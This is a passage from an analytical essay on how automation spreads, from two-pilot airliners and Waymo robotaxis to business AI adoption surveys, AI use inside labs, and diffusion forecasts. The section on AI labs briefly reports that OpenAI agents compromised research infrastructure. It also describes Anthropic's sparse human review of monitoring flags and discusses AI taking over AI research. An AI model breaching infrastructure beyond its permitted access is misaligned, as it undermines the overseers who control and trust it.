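In March 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration. The task force reported in July that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, and that adding a third crew member would not make it safer. It reached a similar view of the planned 757 and 767. Part of its evidence was that jets already flying with two pilots had safety records no worse than those of jets with three, though the two groups differed in age, size and routes, which weakened the comparison.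 But a third crew member did not guarantee a better lookout. In 1978 a Boeing 727 with three crew and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had hit a small plane over San Diego.

The union accepted the result, as it had agreed to do. Boeing had designed the 767 with an engineer's station and had to convert aircraft already under construction. The 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982, and the two-pilot 747-400, the largest airliner of the time, followed in 1989. Boeing delivered its last 747 with an engineer's station in 1991. Within about a decade of the report, almost every new Western airliner needed only two pilots, but engineers kept working on older aircraft for many years.

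The 1981 report ended the veto that the union had held through its contracts and the threat of a strike, because both sides had promised to abide by the report's conclusion. The report did not change the technology or the certification test.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that they gave more than half a million rides a week in November. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers.

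Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the result depends on how comparable the human driving really is. Analysts must match the kinds of road and estimate how many minor injuries people never report. Most of the miles were on city streets, so the figure is weak evidence about freeways. It is also weak evidence about deaths. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so 270 million miles would bring about 3.4 deaths at that rate. A fleet no safer than average would have a 15% chance of recording one death or none.

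On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Several of the company's cars had driven into a section closed for construction, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

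A regulator who looked only at the average injury rate might have left the driverless cars alone. Suppose a million freeway rides would cause 100 injuries with human drivers and 18 with driverless cars. A ban would then lead to 82 more injuries if every passenger rode with a human driver instead, so it looks indefensible on these numbers.

An unusual failure can still be a reason to act. The 18 comes from past conditions, and a car that misreads a closure has revealed a situation the average did not cover. Human drivers also make mistakes largely independently of one another, but all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, and several Waymo cars made the same error at the same place. A shared flaw that has injured no one can injure many people in one night, and they may be road workers and police who never chose to ride. Such a flaw is also easier to correct than human carelessness,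 so a temporary ban can lead to a repair that would help on every later trip.

The visibility of crashes also influences regulators, for worse reasons. Officials can expect blame for a crash they allowed and little credit for crashes they prevented, so they may restrict a machine that is safer overall. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this fear of blame from a real concern about safety, but one useful sign is whether the regulator names a fault and the evidence that would end the restriction.

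A single crash badly damaged Cruise, Waymo's former rival. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about twenty feet as it pulled over. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because it found that Cruise had not been open about the dragging. A good average crash rate could not repair the damage done by doubts about the company's candour. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

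### What each kind of rule did

In Griliches's terms, some of these rules moved a curve's starting date, and others changed its slope or its ceiling.

| Kind of rule | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Weight limit for two-pilot airliners, 1948–65; freeway ban on Waymo, 2026 | Delayed the start for large aircraft; limits driverless taxis to other roads |
| Permits | Workload test for airliners, 1965 | Allowed a start, but buyers and unions set the pace |
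| Requires for new units | Stability control | Roughly halved the 10-to-90 time and raised the ceiling to 100% |
| Requires retrofits | Positive train control | Created nearly the whole curve, five years late |
| Voluntary promise | Automatic braking | Probably sped adoption, by an uncertain amount and to a low standard |

Old requirements can also forbid new designs by accident. Federal standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a car without pedals may be illegal however well it drives. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles. Lifting such a ban makes a new design possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to buy it. The elevator code allowed elevators without operators from 1921, but office owners waited until 1950 to adopt them.

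Liability rules instead change the payoff from automating. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they had no driver to ticket. It is too early to measure any effect on adoption, but a simple example shows how liability could encourage or discourage it. Suppose an injury crash costs $200,000 and human-driven taxis have one every million miles, so crashes cost 20 cents a mile. A driverless fleet with 82% fewer crashes would pay 3.6 cents. If each company bears the full cost of its own crashes, the driverless company saves 16.4 cents a mile by being safer. That gives it a private incentive to expand, which railroads never had with train control.

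However, juries may treat the two kinds of crash differently. If they awarded more than about five and a half times as much when a machine caused the injury, the saving would disappear and the safer fleet would cost more to insure.

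## AI in workplaces: surveys and usage records

AI systems, unlike new cars, are not registered when a business starts using them, so statisticians have to ask firms or workers about AI, or infer its use from payments and from the records of the companies that sell it. For autumn 2026, the official survey puts the share of US businesses using AI at 25%, and a count of payments puts it at 56%. Some sources cover all AI, while others cover only generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. ChatGPT and Claude are generative AI tools that run on large language models (LLMs).

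### A question that keeps changing

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks to part of a sample of 1.2 million American businesses. About 20,000 respond each time, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve analysis. Since September 2023 the survey has included a question on whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025.

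The original question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts this with simple tasks like drafting emails. A bakery that wrote its advertisements with AI could reasonably have answered no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the change as a natural experiment on wording, because firms can't have changed their behaviour that much in a few weeks.

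Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the bureau's new question, arguing that AI in hiring or accounting matters as much as AI in production. It also reports that a Census economist objected because the bureau would lose its record of growth in AI adoption since 2023. If the old and new series are joined, adoption rises from 3.7% to 24.6% by October 2026, but about a third of that rise came from the change in wording.

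Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results under the broader wording. They rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 19.8% in April and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The bureau then changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports this wording from the bureau's latest data file. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people, though the usual variation between surveys would hide an effect of about a point.

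Large firms use AI most. In Willison's averages of six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 24% in each size group below 50 employees. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nineteen.

Among EU firms with at least ten workers, AI use rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat asks firms about a list of specific technologies. The American survey gave similar figures around the end of 2025, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to rank the two economies.

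### Why the surveys disagree

Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use the Real-Time Population Survey to ask workers about their own use of generative AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty goes to senior executives, and the third survey is the Census Bureau's. The table also includes a second version of the Census figure, which weights each firm by its number of employees and comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

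| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Businesses | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses LLMs | 54% |
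| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

The way a survey weights firms affects its results because most firms are small, but most workers work for larger ones. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. A survey that counts each firm equally therefore mainly measures adoption by small businesses, and could report a low rate even if all the largest employers had adopted AI.

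The Census Bureau's own weighted figure suggests that firm size explains less than a quarter of the gap between the bureau's 18% and the executives' 78%. Weighting raises the Census result by 14 points, to 32%, which leaves a gap of 46 points. Allen, however, thinks firm size probably explains a considerable part of the gap.

Several other differences could explain that gap. Executives may know more about their firm's AI than whoever completes the Census form, where about one respondent in ten chose "do not know". Census respondents may also assume that the question is about substantial use. Allen suggests that some executives may exaggerate because they are under pressure to show that they are using AI to cut costs. The surveys do not show how much each difference contributes.

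The workers' answers are also too high to fit the Census figure, since 41% of workers reported using AI at work but, by that figure, only 32% are at firms that use it. Some of them probably use AI that their employer has not adopted, or that the person filling in the firm's form doesn't know about. The Census Bureau found signs of this when it asked separately about workers' tasks. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

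Weighted by employment, that 23% becomes 41%, the same figure as in the worker survey. The match is a coincidence, because the weighted figure counts every worker at a firm that uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves. Either Census respondents still miss a good deal of AI use or the worker survey overstates it. The worker survey also covers government employees and the self-employed, whom a survey of employers mostly leaves out.

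Weighted in the same way, the Census figure for early October 2026 is about 34%. This is the sum of Willison's rate for each size group multiplied by that group's share of employment. The true figure is probably higher, because the single rate for firms with 250 or more employees doesn't reflect the higher AI use among the largest of them.

Payment records don't depend on what respondents know or admit. According to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), Ramp, which handles spending for more than 85,000 American businesses, found that 55.9% of them paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data cover only Ramp's customers, who may well be keener on new software than other firms, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the figure as more than half of all businesses. Payment records also leave out free tools and anything a firm buys through another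 supplier, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly use AI. Benaich notes that 36% of those respondents were at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Census survey is the best source for the share of American firms that use AI, because it is the only one of these surveys designed to represent all American firms.

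### How much of the work AI does

A firm counts as an adopter in the Census survey if it used AI at least once in two weeks. Daily use is much less common than occasional use. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35% used it in the previous week, and 12% used it every day that week.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If the 41% of American workers who use generative AI also spent 1.5 hours a week on it, that would be about 1.5% of all working hours. Hours of use are an imperfect measure of work done, since an hour with AI may replace three hours without it, but 1.5% is still far below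 the 69% or 78% in the headlines.

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI use it in no more than three business functions. Sales and marketing is the most common (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

AI companies have far more detailed records of what people do with their products than surveys can provide. The most extensive published set is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations from August 2025, along with requests from businesses. The data are more than a year old, so they are better evidence of patterns of use than of current levels.

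The researchers divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. The resulting index is 1 when the two shares are equal. India had 7.2% of all use but an index of 0.27, which implies that it had about 27% of the working-age population in the countries compared. Israel had the highest index at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.6, while Nigeria's was 0.2. Working-age people in Israel therefore used Claude about 35 times as much, on average, as those in Nigeria. The index covers only one company's product, so it understates AI use in countries where people prefer a rival.

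Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 36% of conversations worldwide and over half of those in India. Education's share rose from 9% to 12% in eight months.

People also delegated more over the same eight months. The share of conversations that Appel and colleagues call "directive", in which the user hands over a whole task with little discussion, rose from 27% to 39%. Users may have trusted the models more as they improved, or become better at giving instructions. The measured level depends partly on the software that sorted the conversations. A newer model classified 49% of the August conversations as automation, which includes directive use, while an older model classified 45% that way.

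After the researchers adjusted for differences in tasks, people in countries with little Claude use were more likely to delegate whole tasks to Claude, while those in heavy-use countries more often worked through a task with it. Delegation is therefore not simply a sign of experience with AI.

Businesses delegate most when their own software sends requests to Claude through a programming interface (API), without a person typing. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude's website. The Census found that 66% of firms using AI rely on it only to assist with tasks that people do. Both findings can be true because the API figure is a share of requests, while the Census figure is a share of firms. One company that automates its invoices can send more requests in a day than a thousand small firms that use a chatbot to draft letters.

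These businesses used Claude most for tasks that cost more than average, which suggests that what the model could do mattered more to them than price. The researchers point to missing context, the company information a model needs for a complex task, as a bigger obstacle than price. Collecting that information can require new databases and new ways of working, much as telephone companies had to reorganise their billing and numbering before they could automate switching.

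Usage records alone can't show what share of all work is done with AI. Anthropic can count the tasks people gave to Claude, but not those they did without it. The 77% is a share of the work that businesses sent to Claude, so it could stay the same even if AI's share of all work rose tenfold.

### Effects on jobs and pay

Some firms should need fewer people if AI is already doing much of the work. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, according to Tabarrok, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier.

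These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI rather than of all firms, though this is unclear. In the first round, 5.4% reported some effect when only about 5% of firms were using AI. A firm might also answer "no change" if AI had let it avoid hiring someone.

Nine in ten executives likewise told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, but on average they expect it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

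Records of pay and hours are better evidence of AI's effects than opinions. For a 2025 study, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots seemed useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official employment records and compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. But they found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the margins of error ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

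A time saving of 3% is about an hour a week, so a large effect on pay would have been surprising. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions, so the result provides little evidence about agents, the newer systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

AI may also affect people who have not been hired yet, whom a study of existing workers can miss. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They inferred exposure from occupation and did not know whether employers used AI, so other problems in those occupations could account for part of the fall. Young women similarly lost entry-level jobs when telephone exchanges were automated in the 1920s and 1930s,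 although their overall employment held up.

Job cuts may depend more on how a firm uses AI than on whether it does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for those differences between firms, it found no significant link between cuts and workers' use of AI in their own tasks. This is only a correlation, and a firm that already planned to cut staff might have invested in AI for that reason.

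### Inside the AI laboratories

An ordinary firm may hold back from using AI because its managers don't know what AI can do, the cost is too high, or the firm's records are on paper. Companies that develop AI face few of these obstacles. Their staff use the newest models, often before anyone else can, and most of their work is already on computers. If people at these companies still do part of a task themselves, it is most likely because AI can't yet do that part well enough.

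In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day in mid-August. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures measure activity, so agent work counts the same whether or not it produces anything useful.

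Completed tasks are a better measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the agents finished 23% without help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a researcher needs three hours for a task, spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work, and has to do the task from scratch if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, so delegating saves about 11 minutes. At 46%, the average falls to 2.12 hours and the saving rises to about 53 minutes.

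Some of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers chose to delegate, since OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team moved half of its delegated tasks from the harder type to the easier one, its overall success rate would rise by 27 points without any improvement in the agents.

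People at OpenAI still decide what to work on. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the company's agents produced, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the first half of the year needed a person to intervene at least once. Reliability problems can also interrupt adoption, even at a company this enthusiastic. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it under much tighter restrictions.

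Anthropic rates its work on a scale that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, AI is not involved. At the fourth, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. At the fifth, nobody needs to be involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the scale as a way for the public to track how much AI contributes to building its successors.

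*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, states that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, weighted by how long the work would have taken people. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but none of it reached the fifth level of involvement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. A model may misjudge its own contribution, so the rapid rise is more convincing than the exact figure of 26%.

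Google DeepMind described a similar division of work in October 2026, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Heavy use of AI does not guarantee a matching gain in output. In the same October report, DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October statement deserves more weight because it was based on a measured index of the models' abilities, although the situation may have changed by then.

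METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There was also no comparison group working without AI.

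### The counterpart of an operatorless elevator

An adopter share of 25%, 56% or even 100% is compatible with almost no automation in the sense that matters for wages. If the Census Bureau had asked the owners of new office towers in 1940 whether they used automatic control "in any" of their elevators' functions, nearly all could have said yes, because machinery levelled the cars and chose the stops. Every car would still have had an operator.

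The closest matches come from the AI companies' own records.

| AI measure | Latest figure | Elevator equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses that used AI in any function | 25% | Buildings with any automatic control, with or without operators |
| Business requests to Claude that hand over tasks | 77% (August 2025) | Share of automatic equipment that runs without an operator, ignoring manual elevators |
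| Anthropic research and development that Claude leads | 26% | Operatorless cars with a starter in the lobby, if one person supervises many tasks |
| DeepMind code changes that need no person to steer or contribute | about 12% | Rides without an operator |
| Anthropic research and development that needs no people | 0% | Operatorless cars without a starter |

The two Anthropic rows differ in how much supervision remains. A 1950s office building that kept one starter for a bank of elevators without operators saved most of the operators' wages. Work that Claude leads is comparable if one person can oversee dozens of tasks, but not if each task needs someone's attention throughout.

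Some of Anthropic's supervision already works at the larger scale. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity for further checks each week, and people review only about 50 of them, IT之家 reports. But this monitoring is for detecting dangerous behaviour, so someone still has to judge the quality of the work, and the figures don't show how long that takes.

DeepMind's 12% comes closest to measuring work done without an attendant, but it is a share of output, at a company whose staff are unusually well placed to use AI. An installation share would be the percentage of new processes that normally run without an attendant. If an insurer set up 200 processes this year for jobs such as checking claims or answering customers, and 30 of them normally ran from start to finish without anyone attending to individual cases, its installation share would be 15%. Neither the Census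 Bureau nor the AI companies publish such a figure.

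## Forecasting AI adoption from past curves

Forecasters have no installation share for AI, so they have to extend some other series, usually the share of firms that use AI, along an S-shaped curve. Early data give them almost no information about where that curve will level off.

### Three ceilings that fit the same data

In a hypothetical survey, the share of firms using a new technology is 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% in five successive years. Three forecasters each fit a logistic curve to these figures, assuming ceilings of 30%, 60% and 95% respectively.

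| | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate b | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Year 1 (survey: 2%) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Year 2 (survey: 3%) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Year 3 (survey: 5%) | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Year 4 (survey: 7%) | 7.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Year 5 (survey: 10%) | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Year 7 | 17% | 20% | 21% |
| Year 10 | 26% | 39% | 48% |
| Year 15 | 30% | 57% | 85% |

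Every curve comes within 0.4 points of every observation, a difference that rounding alone could explain. Yet by year 15 the highest forecast is almost three times the lowest.

With a ceiling *K*, growth is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*/*K*). When the share *s* is 5%, the term in brackets is 0.83 for the lowest ceiling and 0.95 for the highest, and a slightly larger b offsets the difference. The ceiling becomes visible only as growth slows, which on a logistic curve starts when the share reaches half the ceiling.

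Adoption can level off well short of 100%. Hybrid corn stopped at 30 to 60% of acreage on the western edge of the Corn Belt, and cutting machines stayed below 2% in anthracite mines.

The Census Bureau's figure for AI use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% of firms in eleven months, but this rise is also consistent with very different ceilings on the share of firms that eventually adopt AI. If the ceiling is 30%, a curve through the two figures reaches nine tenths of it in spring 2027. With a ceiling of 60%, the curve reaches that point at the end of 2030, and with a ceiling of 95%, in early 2033. In autumn 2027 the three curves would be at 28%, 34% and 35% respectively, so another year of surveys could rule out the lowest ceiling but probably not distinguish between the other two.

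### A growth rate chosen by judgement

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, forecast how exposed 236 American occupations will be to AI agents by 2030. For each task in an occupation, they multiply four scores: the task's importance, AI's ability to do it, how far an agent can finish it without a person, and how widely firms in the region have deployed agents. If the results for an occupation's tasks add up to 0.35 or more, the occupation is at "moderate risk". They model deployment as a logistic curve, which requires a growth rate, a midpoint and a ceiling.

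They first fitted a curve to nine yearly observations of AI use from McKinsey's surveys, from 2017 to 2025. The growth rate was 0.25, with an R² of 0.70, so the curve accounted for 70% of the variation. That is a loose fit, and they acknowledge that adoption did not follow a clean S-curve in those years. They treated 0.25 as a minimum, because the surveys covered every kind of AI, and took a maximum of about 2.1 from a forecast by the research firm Gartner. For the San Francisco Bay Area, they chose a growth rate of 0.85, with a ceiling of 92%.

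| Growth rate | Origin | 10-to-90 time | Bay Area occupations at moderate risk by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Fit to the share of job advertisements mentioning AI | 34 years | none |
| 0.25 | Fit to McKinsey's surveys | 18 years | none |
| 0.40 | "Conservative" scenario | 11 years | 2.5% |
| 0.85 | Main forecast | 5 years | 70.8% |
| 1.20 | "Aggressive" scenario | 4 years | 87.3% |

The "none" in the top two rows comes from putting the fitted rates into the paper's formula and leaving everything else unchanged. At a rate of 0.25, deployment in 2027 falls from 84% to 61%, and the score of credit analysts, who are among the most exposed, falls from 0.43 to 0.31. Both fitted rates for the Bay Area lie below the paper's most conservative scenario, although Gupta and Kumar write that their scenarios bracket both the assumed rate and the one fitted to job advertisements.

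The assumed midpoint is also hard to believe. It puts Bay Area firms halfway to the adoption ceiling in spring 2024, but in March 2026 OpenAI's agents could finish only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

Agents may well spread faster than earlier kinds of AI, and Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that much depends on the growth rate. They report that their scores had no relationship with changes in employment between 2023 and 2024 (correlation of −0.04). They predicted a correlation stronger than −0.15 for the following year and promised to publish the result either way.

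In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) makes the opposite adjustment. Barr models AI adoption as a series of waves and makes the latest 30% less steep than the one before, because tests had shown that agents could do only a limited amount by themselves. Both adjustments are defensible, but neither is based on data on how fast agents spread.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect, as the median outcome, that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term doesn't mean minor.

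Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the development of AI methods from the building of products, the first use of those products and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan gives software as an example. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps, and the last stage would be extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published on their newsletter of the same name, they write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view.

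They expect delay partly because of how organisations work. Earlier technology has already sped up much of the work that AI can do, so something else, such as a regulation, often holds a firm back. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the problems caused by the delay are obvious. They also expect liability to slow adoption. A doctor may let AI transcribe notes, but malpractice law and professional codes discourage letting it make the diagnosis.

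AI spreads most slowly in safety-critical uses. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

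Factory electrification supports this account, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and their work before motors brought much benefit. So does the flight engineer, whose job union contracts preserved after much of the need for it had gone. The 1950s office elevator is harder to reconcile with it. Elevators carried nervous passengers up tall shafts, yet nearly all new installations became automatic within about a decade once the machine could do the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the speed limit applied earlier, during the preceding half century of product work on doors and group control. But that would still mean a capable product can spread quickly even where mistakes are dangerous.

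### The case for fast diffusion

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a budget and training before it can install a sepsis tool, while a doctor can just open a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

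Those figures are adopter shares, and they depend heavily on the question asked. In 2024, only about 12% of doctors in an American Medical Association survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor used AI for help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

The two sides also disagree about what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours can understate importance, because an official could get a national tariff policy from a single chat. That is true of AI's influence on decisions, but hours are a better measure of its effect on wages and jobs, because an employer saves money only on work that people stop doing.

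AI differs from an elevator or a harvester in four ways that should speed it up.

AI needs little new equipment, so a firm that already has computers can start using it without scrapping anything. This avoids the two-decade lag between a feature reaching new cars and reaching most cars on the road. Hybrid corn also needed no new machinery, and it took over some districts in under five years. But adoption can be slow even when the equipment is ready. The deep subway elevators in northern Manhattan have been able to run without operators since the 1970s, but they still have operators.

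**One model can do many tasks.** A language model can draft contracts and check invoices, whereas an elevator controller could only run elevators. The model's developer can spread the cost over millions of customers, and someone who has learned to use it for one task can learn the next more easily. Corn farmers bought tractors in large numbers only when one machine could do most of their field work. Electric motors were just as versatile, but factories took more than thirty years to adopt them because each factory had to reorganise separately.

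**Updates reach every user at once.** An elevator company had to convert elevators one building at a time, but an AI company can replace the model behind a service overnight. 4G mobile networks, which built on existing masts and customers, reached the average country in two years. People can still leave an available improvement unused, as owners of new automatic elevators did when they kept paying operators. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. That changed when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

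**AI can do some of the work of installing itself.** A telephone company needed two to three years to prepare an exchange for dialling, and much of that time went on planning, record-keeping and training. An AI agent can write the software that links it to a firm's records, test the result and draft new procedures. No earlier machine in this comparison could do this. The nearest precedent is the diesel locomotive, which later buyers put into service faster than earlier ones, perhaps because others had worked out how to use it. But faster engineering would not have removed the delays to positive train control over radio frequencies and antenna sites. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

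### Feedback from partial automation

If AI can help install AI, it can also help improve it. Tom Davidson developed this argument in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. When AI automates part of AI research, researchers can concentrate on the rest, so research speeds up and produces AI that can automate more of it. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

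A toy version shows how the feedback works. Suppose that researchers working alone would add five percentage points a year to the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks at almost no cost and people move to the others, research runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, and the share grows at

df/dt = 0.05 / (1 − f)

Research is 1.25 times as fast when *f* is 20%, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. Going from 20% to 90% takes 6.3 years, compared with 14 without the feedback.

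This result assumes that each extra point takes the same amount of research. If the remaining tasks are harder, so that each point takes 1/(1 − *f*) times as much research as the first, the two effects cancel and the change takes 14 years. Experiments that need scarce computing time would slow it further, because freeing researchers does not make more computing time available. Evidence from the laboratories is mixed so far. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own.

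Past automation offers only loose parallels to AI adoption. Otis's work on apartment-house elevators helped its engineers with office towers, but decades of partial automation did not make the operator's last few tasks any quicker to automate. Elevators, however, could not help design their own improvements, as AI might.

The feedback Davidson describes would make AI more capable, but firms could still be slow to use it. The AI Futures Project answers that the laboratories matter most. They face little regulation, and their staff are skilled at using AI. Once they have systems far more capable than people, those systems could help clear obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think such obstacles lie outside the technology, so improving its design can't remove them. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially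 if AI learns to improve itself.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Their case for slow diffusion therefore applies to productive work, not to every effect of AI.

### How recent forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

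| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
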